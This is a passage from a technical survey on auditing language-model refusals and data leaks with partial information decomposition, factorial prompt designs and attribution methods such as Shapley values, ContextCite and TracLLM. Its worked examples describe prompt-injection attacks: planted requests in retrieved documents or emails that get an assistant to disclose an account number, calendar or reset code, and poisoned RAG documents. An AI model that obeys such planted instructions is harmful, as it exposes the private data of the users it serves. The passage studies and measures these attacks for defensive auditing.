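2. Combine the variants independently, so that each system prompt occurs with every user turn and every document.
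3. Define a target with a few possible values, such as refusal or answer, leak or no leak, or which tool the model calls.
4. Run the model on each combination and find the probability of each value of the target.
5. Multiply these by the probabilities of the combinations to get a joint table, and compute the atoms from it.

Variants are easiest to interpret if they differ in one respect. Weidener and colleagues wrote their main set of prompts in groups of three that pose the same protein-design task and differ mainly in how dangerous the target protein is. An earlier benchmark with the same name, *RefusalBench* (2025), varies retrieved text in a similar way. It uses a language model to make only one type of change to a passage, at a chosen intensity, and tests whether a system refuses when the passage no longer supports a clear answer.

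When the auditor combines the variants independently, the sources are uncorrelated, so any redundancy comes from how the model's output depends on them. Because the auditor sets the inputs this way, a difference in refusal rates between two system prompts is an effect of those prompts, apart from sampling error.

The design also avoids most of the estimation problems of the previous sections. Five system prompts, 20 user turns and 10 documents make 1,000 combinations. The auditor chose the probability of each combination, so she doesn't need to model the distribution of embeddings and only the output probabilities are unknown. If the target depends on a single token, such as a yes/no verdict, she may be able to read its probability directly from the model in 1,000 runs, with no sampling error. For longer outputs, she has to run each combination many times and count how often each result occurs.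 With three sources, she can compute all 18 atoms or merge two of the sources to leave fewer atoms.

A published experiment shows what such a calculation looks like. El Yagoubi and colleagues varied who would receive the model's reply (a human or another AI agent) and the format of the reply (plain text or JSON, a structured data format). These rates are averages over four models:

| Recipient | Plain text | JSON |
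|---|---|---|
| Human | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

If the four conditions are equally common, the recipient and the format together give 0.019 bits of information about whether the model leaks. BROJA divides this into 0.005 bits of redundancy, 0.013 bits of synergy and almost no unique information. Synergy is the largest atom because one combination, an agent with plain text, has a clearly different leak rate from the other three. The total is small because the leak rate is high in every condition.

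The synergy comes mostly from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. When the recipient was an agent, its leak rate rose by 23 points in plain text and fell by 9.5 points in JSON. El Yagoubi and colleagues do not consider the recipient effect confirmed for that model, because a follow-up test found no significant difference. An auditor should therefore decompose each model's behaviour separately.

Litvak also ran a two-by-two experiment that varied the framing of the system prompt and of the user prompt. On two Gemini models, the system prompt had a substantially larger effect. In a balanced two-by-two design with a yes/no target, the source with the larger average effect also has more mutual information with the target, and therefore more unique information under any PID measure.

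There can be too many combinations to run. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied refusals of harmless classification tasks, using 15 personas, such as "a Muslim person", and nine wordings of the instructions. For each text, they drew ten of the 135 combinations at random, keeping the personas and wordings balanced. This leaves many cells of the table empty, so an auditor who samples this way will again need the bias corrections for counts.

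The main weakness of a factorial design is its limited coverage of real prompts. Twenty user turns cannot represent everything users ask, and small differences in wording can change a model's behaviour. When Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 3 8B refused 23% of the time on average, but 55% of the time with open-ended wordings that did not force it to choose a label. An auditor can reduce the problem by drawing variants from real logs, using several wordings of each, and repeating the analysis with a new selection. If the atoms change a lot between selections, they reflect the chosen prompts more than the model.

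### Turning free text into a target

Tool calls are the easiest outputs to classify because the software already records which tool the model called. Refusals and leaks usually occur in free text, so someone has to decide what counts as a refusal or a leak.

The simplest way to detect refusals is to look for typical phrases. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it began with words such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Their list also included "no", which could begin an ordinary answer, and they did not check the labels by hand.

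Weidener and colleagues had three language models rate each response on a five-level scale: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-responsive. The models agreed well overall, and when all three disagreed, it was nearly always about the type of refusal. A yes/no label is therefore more reliable than the full scale, but it hides the 15.8% of responses that helped only in part. An auditor could use three values instead: refusal, partial help and full help. More values increase estimation bias and can change the atoms, as in the earlier example with a more detailed log.

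Weidener and colleagues define their main refusal rate in three ways in different places: direct refusals plus non-responsive replies, direct plus indirect refusals, and all three together. The choice barely affects the main results, where the three definitions give 30.4%, 30.2% and 31.5%. It mattered more in the test with alternative system prompts, where one judge labelled 58.1% of responses as non-responsive and the other two labelled 17.3% and 10.5%. Many of the responses given that label were long technical answers, so the researchers left the category out of the refusal rate for that test.

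Labelling errors that correlate with a source are a particular danger for PID. If a judge mislabels long answers more often, and one system prompt produces longer answers, the system prompt will carry information about the judge's label even if it has no effect on refusals. An auditor should check a sample of labels for each variant of each source.

She also needs to decide whether the target is the model's behaviour or the whole service's. Most refusals by the Claude models in the system-prompt test came from a content filter in Anthropic's API. Atoms computed from these refusals would describe the model and the filter together.

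El Yagoubi and colleagues combined three checks to detect leaks. They placed unique marker strings in the private file and searched for them in the reply. They then used pattern matching to search the reply for values from the file, and finally had a language model look for paraphrases and inferences. They counted a reply as a leak if any check found private data that the model had no permission to disclose.

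Permission can be hard to define when a document contains a planted instruction. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a leak by comparing the agent's disclosures with those of a reference run. In one example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The agent then obeys the instruction "send your calendar" in an email that isn't a meeting request. This disclosure doesn't count as a leak, because a genuine request would have produced the same one. If the instruction also asks for a password-reset code and the agent includes it, the code does count as a leak. The agent obeys in both cases, so an auditor who wants to detect every planted instruction it obeys needs a different target.

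Another option is to keep the whole text as the target. Halder and colleagues sorted answers into clusters, which has the problems described earlier. *Which Information Matters?* (Mascarell, L'Homme and El Helou, 2024) used a language model's probabilities instead. It measured how much each sentence of a source document raised the probability of each sentence in a human-written summary, and built PID quantities from these values. It found no synergy in four collections of news summaries.

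They then tested the method on reading questions that can only be answered correctly by combining several sentences, treating each sentence as a source. Synergy was 0.28 for correct answers, 0.26 for incorrect ones and 0.24 for question–answer pairs about an unrelated text, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each case. The method therefore barely distinguishes real synergy from its absence. A target with a few clearly defined categories is safer, although it captures less of the response.

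### A confidentiality rule and a planted request

Suppose an assistant summarises documents and has access to a customer's account number. In half of the runs, the system prompt contains a rule against revealing the number. In half of the runs, independently, the retrieved document contains a planted request to include it. The user turn is always the same, so it carries no information. The model leaks the number at these rates:

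| | No rule | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 0 | 0 |
| Request | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The model leaks in 25% of all runs, so the target has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The request raises the leak rate from 0 to 50% on average and gives 0.311 bits. The rule lowers it from 45% to 5% and gives 0.172 bits. Together they give 0.577 bits. (Some uncertainty remains because the model behaves randomly when the request is present.) BROJA divides the total as follows:

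- Redundant: 0.172 bits
- Unique to the request: 0.140 bits
- Unique to the rule: 0 bits
- Synergistic: 0.266 bits

The zero looks wrong for a rule that cuts leaks from 90% to 10%. To check it, take an observer who knows only whether the request is present. She guesses whether there is a rule by choosing "no rule" with probability 0.9 if the request is present and 0.1 if it is absent. Leaks occur only when the request is present, so 90% of them come with the guess "no rule", which gives a joint probability of $0.25\times0.9=0.225$. The other entries follow in the same way:

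| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| "No rule" | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| "Rule" | 0.025 | 0.475 |

The real rule has the same table, so the observer can use her guess in place of the rule in any decision about leaks and do equally well on average. By BROJA's definition, the rule has no unique information, and all 0.172 of its bits are redundant.

The decomposition counts the rule's protective effect as synergy. Once an observer knows whether the document contains the request, learning whether the rule is present gives her another 0.266 bits about the model's behaviour, all of it synergistic. This makes sense because the rule has no effect unless the request is there.

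An operator therefore cannot use unique information to decide whether to keep the rule. Unique information measures whether the rule predicts leaks in a way that the request cannot. The operator needs the rule's effect on leaks, which the first table gives directly. PID also shows that this effect depends entirely on the request.

Other measures do assign some unique information to the rule:

| Measure | Redundant | Unique to request | Unique to rule | Synergistic |
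|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA, $I_{\min}$ and MMI | 0.172 | 0.140 | 0 | 0.266 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.128 | 0.183 | 0.044 | 0.222 |
| Conditional independence | 0.052 | 0.259 | 0.120 | 0.146 |

The result depends even more on how often the request occurs. The next table keeps the model's leak rates and the BROJA measure, and changes only the share of documents with a planted request:

| Documents with a request | Total | Redundant | Unique to request | Unique to rule | Synergistic |
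|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 0.577 | 0.172 | 0.140 | 0 | 0.266 |
| 90% | 0.571 | 0.078 | 0.015 | 0.346 | 0.132 |
| 100% | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |

The rule has no unique information when at most five-ninths of the documents contain the request. Above that share, an observer who knows only about the request can no longer imitate the rule, and when every document contains the request, all the information is unique to the rule. Two auditors who test the same model with different shares of such documents could therefore measure the same leak rates without error and still report opposite conclusions about the system prompt.

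### Values for a single response

An investigator usually starts with one leak and wants to know what accounts for it. A pointwise measure such as shared exclusions can give values for a single response if she also has a set of prompts to compare it with. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) points out that a measure defining only average atoms does not determine these pointwise values.

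When the request is present in half of the documents, shared exclusions gives these values for three runs that contain it:

| Run | Redundant | Unique to request | Unique to rule | Synergistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak without the rule | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.433 | 0.415 | 1.848 |
| Leak despite the rule | 0.415 | 0.585 | −2.737 | 0.415 | −1.322 |
| No leak, with the rule | −0.170 | −0.415 | 0.511 | 0.337 | 0.263 |

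In the first run, the presence of the request and the absence of the rule both pointed towards a leak. In the second, the large negative value means the rule made the leak look very unlikely, so this run counts as a failure of the rule. In the third, the request pointed towards a leak and the rule pointed against it. These differences disappear in the average, where only 0.044 bits are unique to the rule.

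These values also depend on the set of prompts. The total for the first run is $\log_2(0.9/0.25)=1.848$ bits because the model leaks in 90% of runs with the request and no rule, but in 25% of all runs. If every document contained the request, the model would leak in 50% of all runs, and the same run would have a total of 0.848 bits, all of it due to the missing rule.

### When the output is rare

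The outputs that matter most for safety are often rare. If a model leaks in 0.1% of conversations, the entropy of the target is 0.0114 bits, so the atoms cannot sum to more than that.

Errors that would normally be negligible can then dominate the result. Suppose an auditor has a log of 10,000 conversations with ten leaks, and sorts the system prompts and user turns into 20 clusters each. This gives 400 combinations of clusters, with about 25 conversations in each. Even if the leaks are unrelated to the clusters, most of them will fall in different combinations, and the plug-in estimate of the joint information will be about 0.0053 bits, nearly half of the maximum. Each source alone will appear to give about 0.0014 bits, so false synergy will exceed redundancy by about 0.0025 bits.

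An obvious remedy is oversampling, which means making the rare output more common in the data. This gives more leaks to analyse, but it changes the question. Take the confidentiality example again, and let only 0.2% of the documents in real traffic contain the planted request, which gives a leak rate of 0.1%. The table shows the true BROJA atoms, as shares of the total, for three ways of drawing the data:

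| Data | Total (bits) | Redundant | Unique to request | Unique to rule | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 0.0105 | 5% | 85% | 0% | 10% |
| Request planted in half of the documents | 0.577 | 30% | 24% | 0% | 46% |
| Equal numbers of leaks and non-leaks from real traffic | 0.996 | 15% | 85% | 0% | 0.1% |

Synergy is the largest atom in the second row and almost absent in the third, although the model and its leak rates are the same. In the third row, which represents real traffic, almost every conversation without a leak also lacks the request, so knowing whether the request is present is nearly enough to predict a leak. Planting the request in half of the documents makes its presence less decisive and makes the rule matter more.

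Reweighting can recover the values for real traffic. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours the rare output and corrects for this afterwards:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{leak}]=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{leak}]\right],$$

where $p$ is the real distribution of inputs and $\mathbf 1[\text{leak}]$ is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise. They tested versions of this method on transformers with one, two and four layers and on outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With 65,536 runs, plain sampling would almost never have found such an output, and importance sampling gave better estimates.

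In a factorial design, the auditor can easily correct for this. She measures the leak rate for each combination, then calculates the joint table using how often each combination occurs in real traffic instead of in the design. If the measured rates are exact, this turns the second row of the table into the first. She can report both results, one for the conditions she created and one for actual use.

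The correction is only as accurate as the estimated leak rates for the common combinations. If the auditor runs each of the four combinations 100 times and sees no leaks in the 200 runs without a request, the true leak rate without a request could still be as high as about 1.5%. In real traffic, 99.8% of the documents have no request, so a leak rate of 0.1% among them would double the total number of leaks. The auditor therefore has to run the combinations that look safe many more times, or say that her results cover only leaks caused by the planted request.

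The auditor must also know how common each input is in real use. Wu and Hilton worked with artificial distributions in which each token is independent and has a known probability. The probabilities of real prompts aren't known, so she has to estimate the frequencies of her variants from a log. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which predicts risks in large deployments from smaller tests, has a similar limitation. It covers increases of up to about a thousandfold in the number of queries, but assumes that the kind of query stays the same, which would no longer be true once an attacker learned that planted requests work.

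### The Influence Score for retrieved documents

Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, propose a score based on PID that compares the retrieved documents behind a single response. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of adding retrieved text to a prompt.) Mutual information needs a probability distribution, and the documents for one query are not random variables, so they use semantic entropy instead, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. The usual procedure is to sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups.

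Their starting point is excluded information, the amount that the collection of documents provides but document $i$ lacks. A lower value should mean that the model relies more on document $i$, so the Influence Score is the negative of this quantity. In its final form, for $k$ documents, it is

$$\text{IS}_i=H_S(Y\mid X_1,\ldots,X_k)-H_S(Y\mid X_i),$$

where $H_S$ is the semantic entropy of the answers when the model receives the documents listed. The score is high if the model answers consistently with document $i$ alone, compared with how consistently it answers with all of them.

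The formula departs from PID in one important step. Excluded information is defined with union information, which leaves out synergy. Gerami and colleagues take this definition from *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019), but then replace union information with the drop in entropy when the model receives all the documents together. That drop corresponds to joint information, which includes synergy. The score therefore mixes what document $i$ lacks with what the documents provide only in combination. For two documents and ordinary mutual information, it would be

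$$I(Y;X_1)-I(Y;X_1,X_2)=-(U_2+S).$$

However, the replacement does not change the ranking of the documents. The first term of the score is the same for every document, so the highest-scoring document is the one that makes the model answer most consistently when it is the only one in the prompt. Correct union information would also be the same for every document and would give the same ranking. The ranking therefore depends only on testing each document separately, although PID motivates the score.

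This means the scores can miss synergy. Questions in HotPotQA, one of the three datasets that Gerami and colleagues used, require facts from two Wikipedia articles. If the model's answer is still uncertain with either article alone, both articles can get low scores even though the answer depends on them.

The way Gerami and colleagues compute semantic entropy raises another problem. They divide each similarity score between answers by the sum of all the scores and treat the results as probabilities, rather than grouping the answers by meaning. The scores are equal when all the answers are identical, but also when they all differ from one another to the same degree, so the formula gives the same value in both cases. The printed formula also lacks the minus sign that entropy requires.

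Their main test used five documents for each question, one of which they replaced with a poisoned document written to cause a wrong answer. They collected 1,000 wrong answers for each dataset and scored the five documents for each answer. The poisoned document ranked first in 86% of cases, in the top two in 95%, and in the top three in all cases. Random ranking would put it first 20% of the time.

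The test suits the score because the ranking measures consistency, and a document written to produce a wrong answer probably makes the model give that answer consistently when it is the only document. The test also includes only successful attacks, and it doesn't show how the score ranks harmless documents that each contribute part of an answer.

As a baseline, Gerami and colleagues asked the model to answer the question and name the document it had mainly used. The baseline did almost as well:

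| Model | Dataset | Influence Score: first | Influence Score: top two | Model names the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | HotPotQA | 84% | 92% | 83% |
| | MS MARCO | 77% | 88% | 73% |
| | Natural Questions | 87% | 85% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HotPotQA | 92% | 100% | 85% |
| | MS MARCO | 87% | 96% | 82% |
| | Natural Questions | 86% | 95% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | HotPotQA | 89% | 98% | 87% |
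| | MS MARCO | 85% | 94% | 81% |
| | Natural Questions | 86% | 95% | 82% |

The Influence Score was better in all nine comparisons, but only by 3.6 percentage points on average (85.9% against 82.3%). It also takes much more computation. The baseline needs one query, while Gerami and colleagues report that the Influence Score needs $2k+1$ for $k$ documents, or 11 for five, and each entropy requires several sampled answers.

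One entry in the results is impossible. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the poisoned document ranked first in 87% of cases but in the top two in only 85%. The 85 is probably a misprint for 95, which would bring the column's average to the reported 95%.

In a second experiment, without poisoning, the model answered each question with all five documents, then only the two highest-scoring ones, then only the other three. GPT-4 judged the answer from the top two to be closer to the five-document answer in 88–97% of cases, and most of 16 human judges agreed on nearly all of 20 questions. The exceptions were questions that the model could answer without any documents. This is reasonable evidence that the score finds useful documents, but the experiment did not compare it with a simpler method, such as taking the two documents that the search system ranked highest.

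## Whether the decomposition is more faithful than saliency methods

If PID and a saliency method disagree about which input accounts for a refusal, an auditor would usually choose between them by faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's output. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares PID with saliency methods on refusals, leaks or other safety-relevant outputs. The available evidence consists of small cases with known answers and tests of saliency methods on their own.

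### How researchers test faithfulness

An explanation can be correct without being faithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers from its training and then cites a document that happens to agree. Van Dort and Heuss swapped internal activations between runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a relevant and an irrelevant document. They found that whether the model cited a document depended heavily on shallow cues, such as a name that appears in both the document and the question. A model's citations are therefore weak evidence of what it used to answer.

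Most tests remove parts of the input. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring parts and measures how far the probability of the original response falls. A sufficiency test keeps only those parts and checks whether the model still gives that response. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the parts back in order of their scores. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also uses a more demanding test, which removes random sets of sentences, adds up the scores of the sentences that remain, and checks whether ranking the trials by these sums matches ranking them by the probability of the response.

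Removing part of a prompt can leave it unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may change only because the prompt is damaged. Deletion tests also favour methods that work by removing parts. A method that scores each part by the effect of removing it will, by definition, get the best possible result on a deletion test that removes one part. If the prompt contains two copies of an important instruction, deleting the top-ranked copy changes nothing, so a good explanation scores badly.

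Another approach is to design inputs that reveal which part the model used. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) does this with false facts. In one example, a model has learned that Newport County's football club is based in Newport, but is given one passage that places the club in Ankara and another that places it in Calgary. The model's answer shows which passage it used, or whether it relied on memory. This only works when the sources disagree, so it cannot test explanations of redundant inputs.

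### Gradients and attention

The simplest gradient method measures how fast the probability of the response changes as each token's embedding changes, and adds up the results for each passage. This describes the effect of a tiny change, which may differ greatly from the effect of removing the passage. Integrated gradients instead follows a straight path from a blank input $e'$ to the real input $e$ and averages the gradient along it:

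$$\phi_i=(e_i-e_i')\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{e_i}f\big(e'+t(e-e')\big)\,dt,$$

where $f$ is the model's score for its answer. The values of $\phi_i$ add up to the difference between the scores for the real and blank inputs.

Attention methods rely on the model's attention weights, but a large weight doesn't show that the attended information changed the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that average attention worked nearly as well as their own method for Llama-3-8B, but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

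Sun and colleagues tested both approaches on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how much the five highest scores in the supplied text reduced uncertainty about which source the model had used. When one passage contradicted the model's memory, integrated gradients and attention removed only about 9% of the uncertainty. Feature ablation, which blanks out one token at a time, removed about 20%.

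With two competing passages, feature ablation removed 17.9% and MechLight, Sun and colleagues' method, removed 24.9%. MechLight takes its attention weights from the head that most favours the model's answer over the rival. This requires having both candidate answers in advance, which gave MechLight some advantage.

All the methods were also biased by position when the passages were long. Integrated gradients and feature ablation favoured the passage nearer the question, while the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one, and swapping the passages did not remove the bias. This is a particular problem when comparing a system prompt with a user turn, because the system prompt always comes first. Sun and colleagues note that integrated gradients and attention had scored well on the usual removal tests, which suggests that a method can pass those tests and still give little information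 about which source the model used.

### Removing parts of the prompt

Other methods rerun the model on shortened prompts. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of the response when the prompt contains only the parts in $S$, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts. Leave-one-out scores part $i$ by how much the probability drops when it is removed, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$. The single-text test scores part $i$ by the probability when it is the whole prompt, $v(\{i\})$.

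The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. It is a part's average marginal effect over all orders in which the parts can be added:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The scores add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Ten documents require 1,024 evaluations, so researchers usually sample a few orders.

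ContextCite removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response from which sentences remain, and each sentence's weight is its score. The fit pushes most weights to zero, which works because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 shortened prompts were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

These scores depend on how an input is removed. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a removal method assigned 92% of the credit to the user's question, because the model could hardly produce the original answer without it. An auditor can avoid this by replacing the question with another one, but the scores then depend on the replacement.

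Removing inputs can also miss indirect effects. A system prompt may lead a model to write a cautious sentence, which then leads to a refusal. Scoring the refusal with the earlier sentences held fixed, as ContextCite does for single statements, misses that influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) also traces influence through the generated text, which improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average. However, its method sets negative influences to zero, so it would ignore a safety rule that makes a leak less likely. PID includes indirect effects of either sign if the target is the final outcome of a complete run.

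### When either copy of a rule is enough

Suppose the system prompt and the retrieved document both contain a notice, and the model refuses if either is present. Removing just one notice doesn't stop the refusal, so leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. The Shapley value gives each 1/2, because a notice gets full credit when it is added first and none when it is added second.

An interaction index measures how far the effect of two parts together differs from the sum of their separate effects:

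$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing).$$

In this case it is $1-1-1+0=-1$, which shows that the two notices do the same work. The table compares this model with three others, for a prompt that contains both notices. Each pair of scores is for the system prompt and then the document:

| The model refuses when it finds | Leave-one-out | Single text | Shapley | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
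| Either notice | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| Both notices | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| Exactly one notice | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −2 |
| The system prompt's notice | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

Shapley values do not show whether either notice is enough or both are necessary. Average PID atoms have the same limitation if the auditor includes each notice independently half the time. BROJA then gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy in both cases. Swapping "present" with "absent" and "refusal" with "answer" turns one case into the other, so any measure invariant under relabelling gives them the same atoms.

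Pointwise atoms distinguish the two cases. If either notice is enough for a refusal, the two notices together provide 0.415 bits about the refusal, all of which are redundant under the shared-exclusions measure. If both are necessary, as in the earlier AND example, they provide 2 bits, of which only 0.415 are redundant.

### When only the combination matters

In the two-department example, the model refuses when the department in the system prompt differs from the one in the request. Suppose they differ, and the auditor replaces any missing department with a random one. Either department alone leaves the probability of a refusal at 1/2, the same as with neither, so testing each part alone shows no effect. Leave-one-out gives each part 1/2 and the Shapley value gives each 1/4. These scores show that both parts matter, but not that they matter only in combination. The interaction index shows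 this because it is 1/2 even though neither part has any effect alone.

Averaging Shapley values over many conversations can hide even this. The values for refusal are −1/4 each when the departments match and +1/4 each when they differ, so they average zero across a balanced set. PID gives 1 bit of synergy for the same set under any non-negative measure.

Shapley values can also fail within a single conversation. Suppose two instructions each reverse the model's default, and the two together cancel out, as in the "exactly one notice" row. Each instruction raises the probability of a refusal by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second, so both get a Shapley value of zero. A linear model fitted to the four possible prompts also gives both a weight of zero.

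### When the model ignores one of two matching inputs

Suppose the model uses only the notice in the system prompt, but in every logged conversation the document has a notice exactly when the system prompt does. As with the duplicated notice at the start, PID gives 1 bit of redundancy and nothing unique to either source. Ablation correctly shows that the model uses only the system prompt's notice, because the model stops refusing when the auditor removes that notice but not when she removes the document's.

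More data of the same kind would not help PID, because several different models would produce the same log:

| The model refuses when it finds | Notices always appear together | Each notice appears independently half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Either notice | 1 redundant | 0.311 redundant, 0.5 synergistic |
| Both notices | 1 redundant | 0.311 redundant, 0.5 synergistic |
| Exactly one notice | No information, since the model never refuses | 1 synergistic |
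| The system prompt's notice | 1 redundant | 1 unique to the system prompt |

PID correctly describes the statistical dependence in the log. Someone who wants to predict refusals can look at either source, but it would be wrong to conclude that both influence the model. A few conversations in which the notices disagree are enough for PID to point to the source that does, though only weakly. If the notices agree in 99% of conversations, the system prompt has 0.08 bits of unique information and the other 0.92 bits are still redundant.

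To make causal claims, the auditor needs to choose the inputs herself, vary them independently and rerun the model, as in the factorial design described earlier. She can then see how the model responds to combinations that never occur in the log. She also needs to hold the rest of the prompt constant or randomise it, because otherwise an unrecorded part could still explain the result.

Ablating one part at a time isn't enough either, because it gives both notices a score of zero when either one would suffice alone. Running the model on all four combinations of the two parts, each present or absent, handles every case in the table. The auditor can then summarise the results with Shapley values, interaction indices or PID.

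### Interaction indices compared with PID

The confidentiality example shows how the summaries differ. The model leaks only when the document requests the account number. When the request is present, it leaks in 90% of runs without the rule and 10% of runs with it. When half of the documents contained the request, BROJA assigned no unique information to the rule.

For a prompt with both a request and a rule, the Shapley values are 0.5 for the request and −0.4 for the rule, and the interaction is −0.8. The rule's negative value shows that it prevents leaks. These values don't change with the share of documents that contain a request, whereas BROJA attributed all the information to the rule when every document contained one. But they describe only one prompt and don't measure how often the rule matters in real use.

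A negative interaction can mean that two inputs duplicate each other, as when either notice was enough, or that one blocks the other, as the rule blocks the request here. The sign also depends on the outcome the auditor chooses to explain, so the interaction is +0.8 for the probability of *not* leaking.

Interactions can also cancel when averaged, as redundancy and synergy do in interaction information. If either notice is enough in half of the conversations and both are needed in the rest, the average interaction is zero. PID keeps redundancy and synergy as separate atoms, but by itself it cannot distinguish conversations where either notice is enough from those where both are needed.

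With three parts, an auditor needs seven values (three for single parts, three for pairs and one for all three), compared with 18 atoms in PID. The auditor still has to choose a definition, because different indices weight the other parts differently when calculating a pair's interaction.

### Information scores without a separate redundancy term

*Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) combines information decomposition with the Shapley value. It divides the mutual information among groups of sources and drops the redundancy term. For two sources, the joint term is the information left after accounting for all the pairwise relationships among the sources and the target. The rest goes to the individual sources as in a Shapley value, by averaging over the orders in which their relationships to the target can be added. The values are never negative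 and add up to the total for any number of sources.

When two sources are copies of one bit, each gets 1/2 bit. For XOR, the pair gets the full bit. For AND, each source gets 0.406 bits and the pair gets nothing, because the pairwise relationships determine the whole distribution. In the example that caused trouble for PID, the log of three facts, each source gets 2/3 of a bit.

In the confidentiality example, with a request in half of the documents, the method assigns 0.358 bits to the request, 0.219 bits to the rule and nothing to the pair. This is a more natural result for the rule than BROJA's zero, but it does not show that the rule has an effect only when there is a request. The method also cannot distinguish duplicated information from separate information. If the model ignores one of two matching notices, the method still assigns half a bit to the ignored notice, so it needs randomised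 inputs as much as PID does.

Sengupta and colleagues propose RISE, which scores each part of a prompt by its conditional mutual information with the output, given the other parts. With two sources, this score is the sum of unique and synergistic information, so RISE does not separate them. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, as they do under leave-one-out. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged. These claims conflict, since adding an exact copy of an instruction would have to both leave its score unchanged and reduce it to zero.

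The experiments do not show an advantage over leave-one-out. On 30 examples with GPT-2, both methods had a faithfulness score of 3.79 and an overlap score of 0.0139, with identical standard deviations. A separate test with duplicated and paraphrased text used the paper's measure of credit splitting, where lower is better. RISE scored 0.50, a removal method 0.73, and attention 0.29.

A related score applies to single responses. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by

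$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{response}\mid\text{full prompt})}{\Pr(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt with that token unknown})}.$$

The score's denominator is an average over every possible replacement for the token, each weighted by the probability the model assigns it. This avoids the damaged prompts that deletion produces. The score is the pointwise form of conditional mutual information, so it also combines unique and synergistic information. If another copy of an instruction makes a token easy to predict, that token will get a score near zero.

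### Tests with planted instructions and retrieved documents

The duplicate problem has a large effect in practice. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents of more than 10,000 words on average. They divided each document into 100-word passages and asked several methods to find the passages responsible for the wrong answer. In a second test, they added five false texts about each question to the database of a retrieval system, which then supplied 50 texts to the model. The table shows the share of the selected passages or texts that were malicious, over three datasets in each test:

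| Method | Planted instructions | False retrieved texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05–0.08 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Model cites its own sources | 0.21–0.25 | 0.61–0.74 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 |
| Shapley, from a few random orders | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 |
| ContextCite | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Single text | 0.94–0.98 | 0.75–0.87 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 |

Leave-one-out did badly, as expected from the example with two notices, because four other copies remained each time it removed one. Shapley values should share the credit equally, but Wang and colleagues used only five random orders for the planted instructions. If any one copy is enough, only the first copy in each order gets credit. Five orders would then credit an average of 3.4 of the five copies, or 67%, which is close to the measured precision.

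TracLLM scores large groups of passages, discards the lowest-scoring groups and divides the rest until single passages remain. It averages only the largest marginal effects and can combine the results of several scoring methods. It took 48 to 119 times as long as testing each passage alone, which did as well or almost as well on planted instructions and was only 0.02 to 0.03 worse on false texts.

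The single-text method succeeded in these tests because one malicious text was generally enough to cause the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues point out that the method can fail when the model has to combine texts, such as "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". ContextCite's own tests were also biased towards simple cases. It ranked a planted instruction first more than 95% of the time, but those tests did not include the five identical copies that Wang and colleagues used.

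In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) looked for the sets of two to five documents whose joint removal most reduced the probability of the original response. On 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with ten documents, exact Shapley values identified 70–80% of the documents in these sets, and leave-one-out identified 52–62%. For sets of five, leave-one-out identified about 60%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. ContextCite matched the exact Shapley values with 100 evaluations instead of 1,024.

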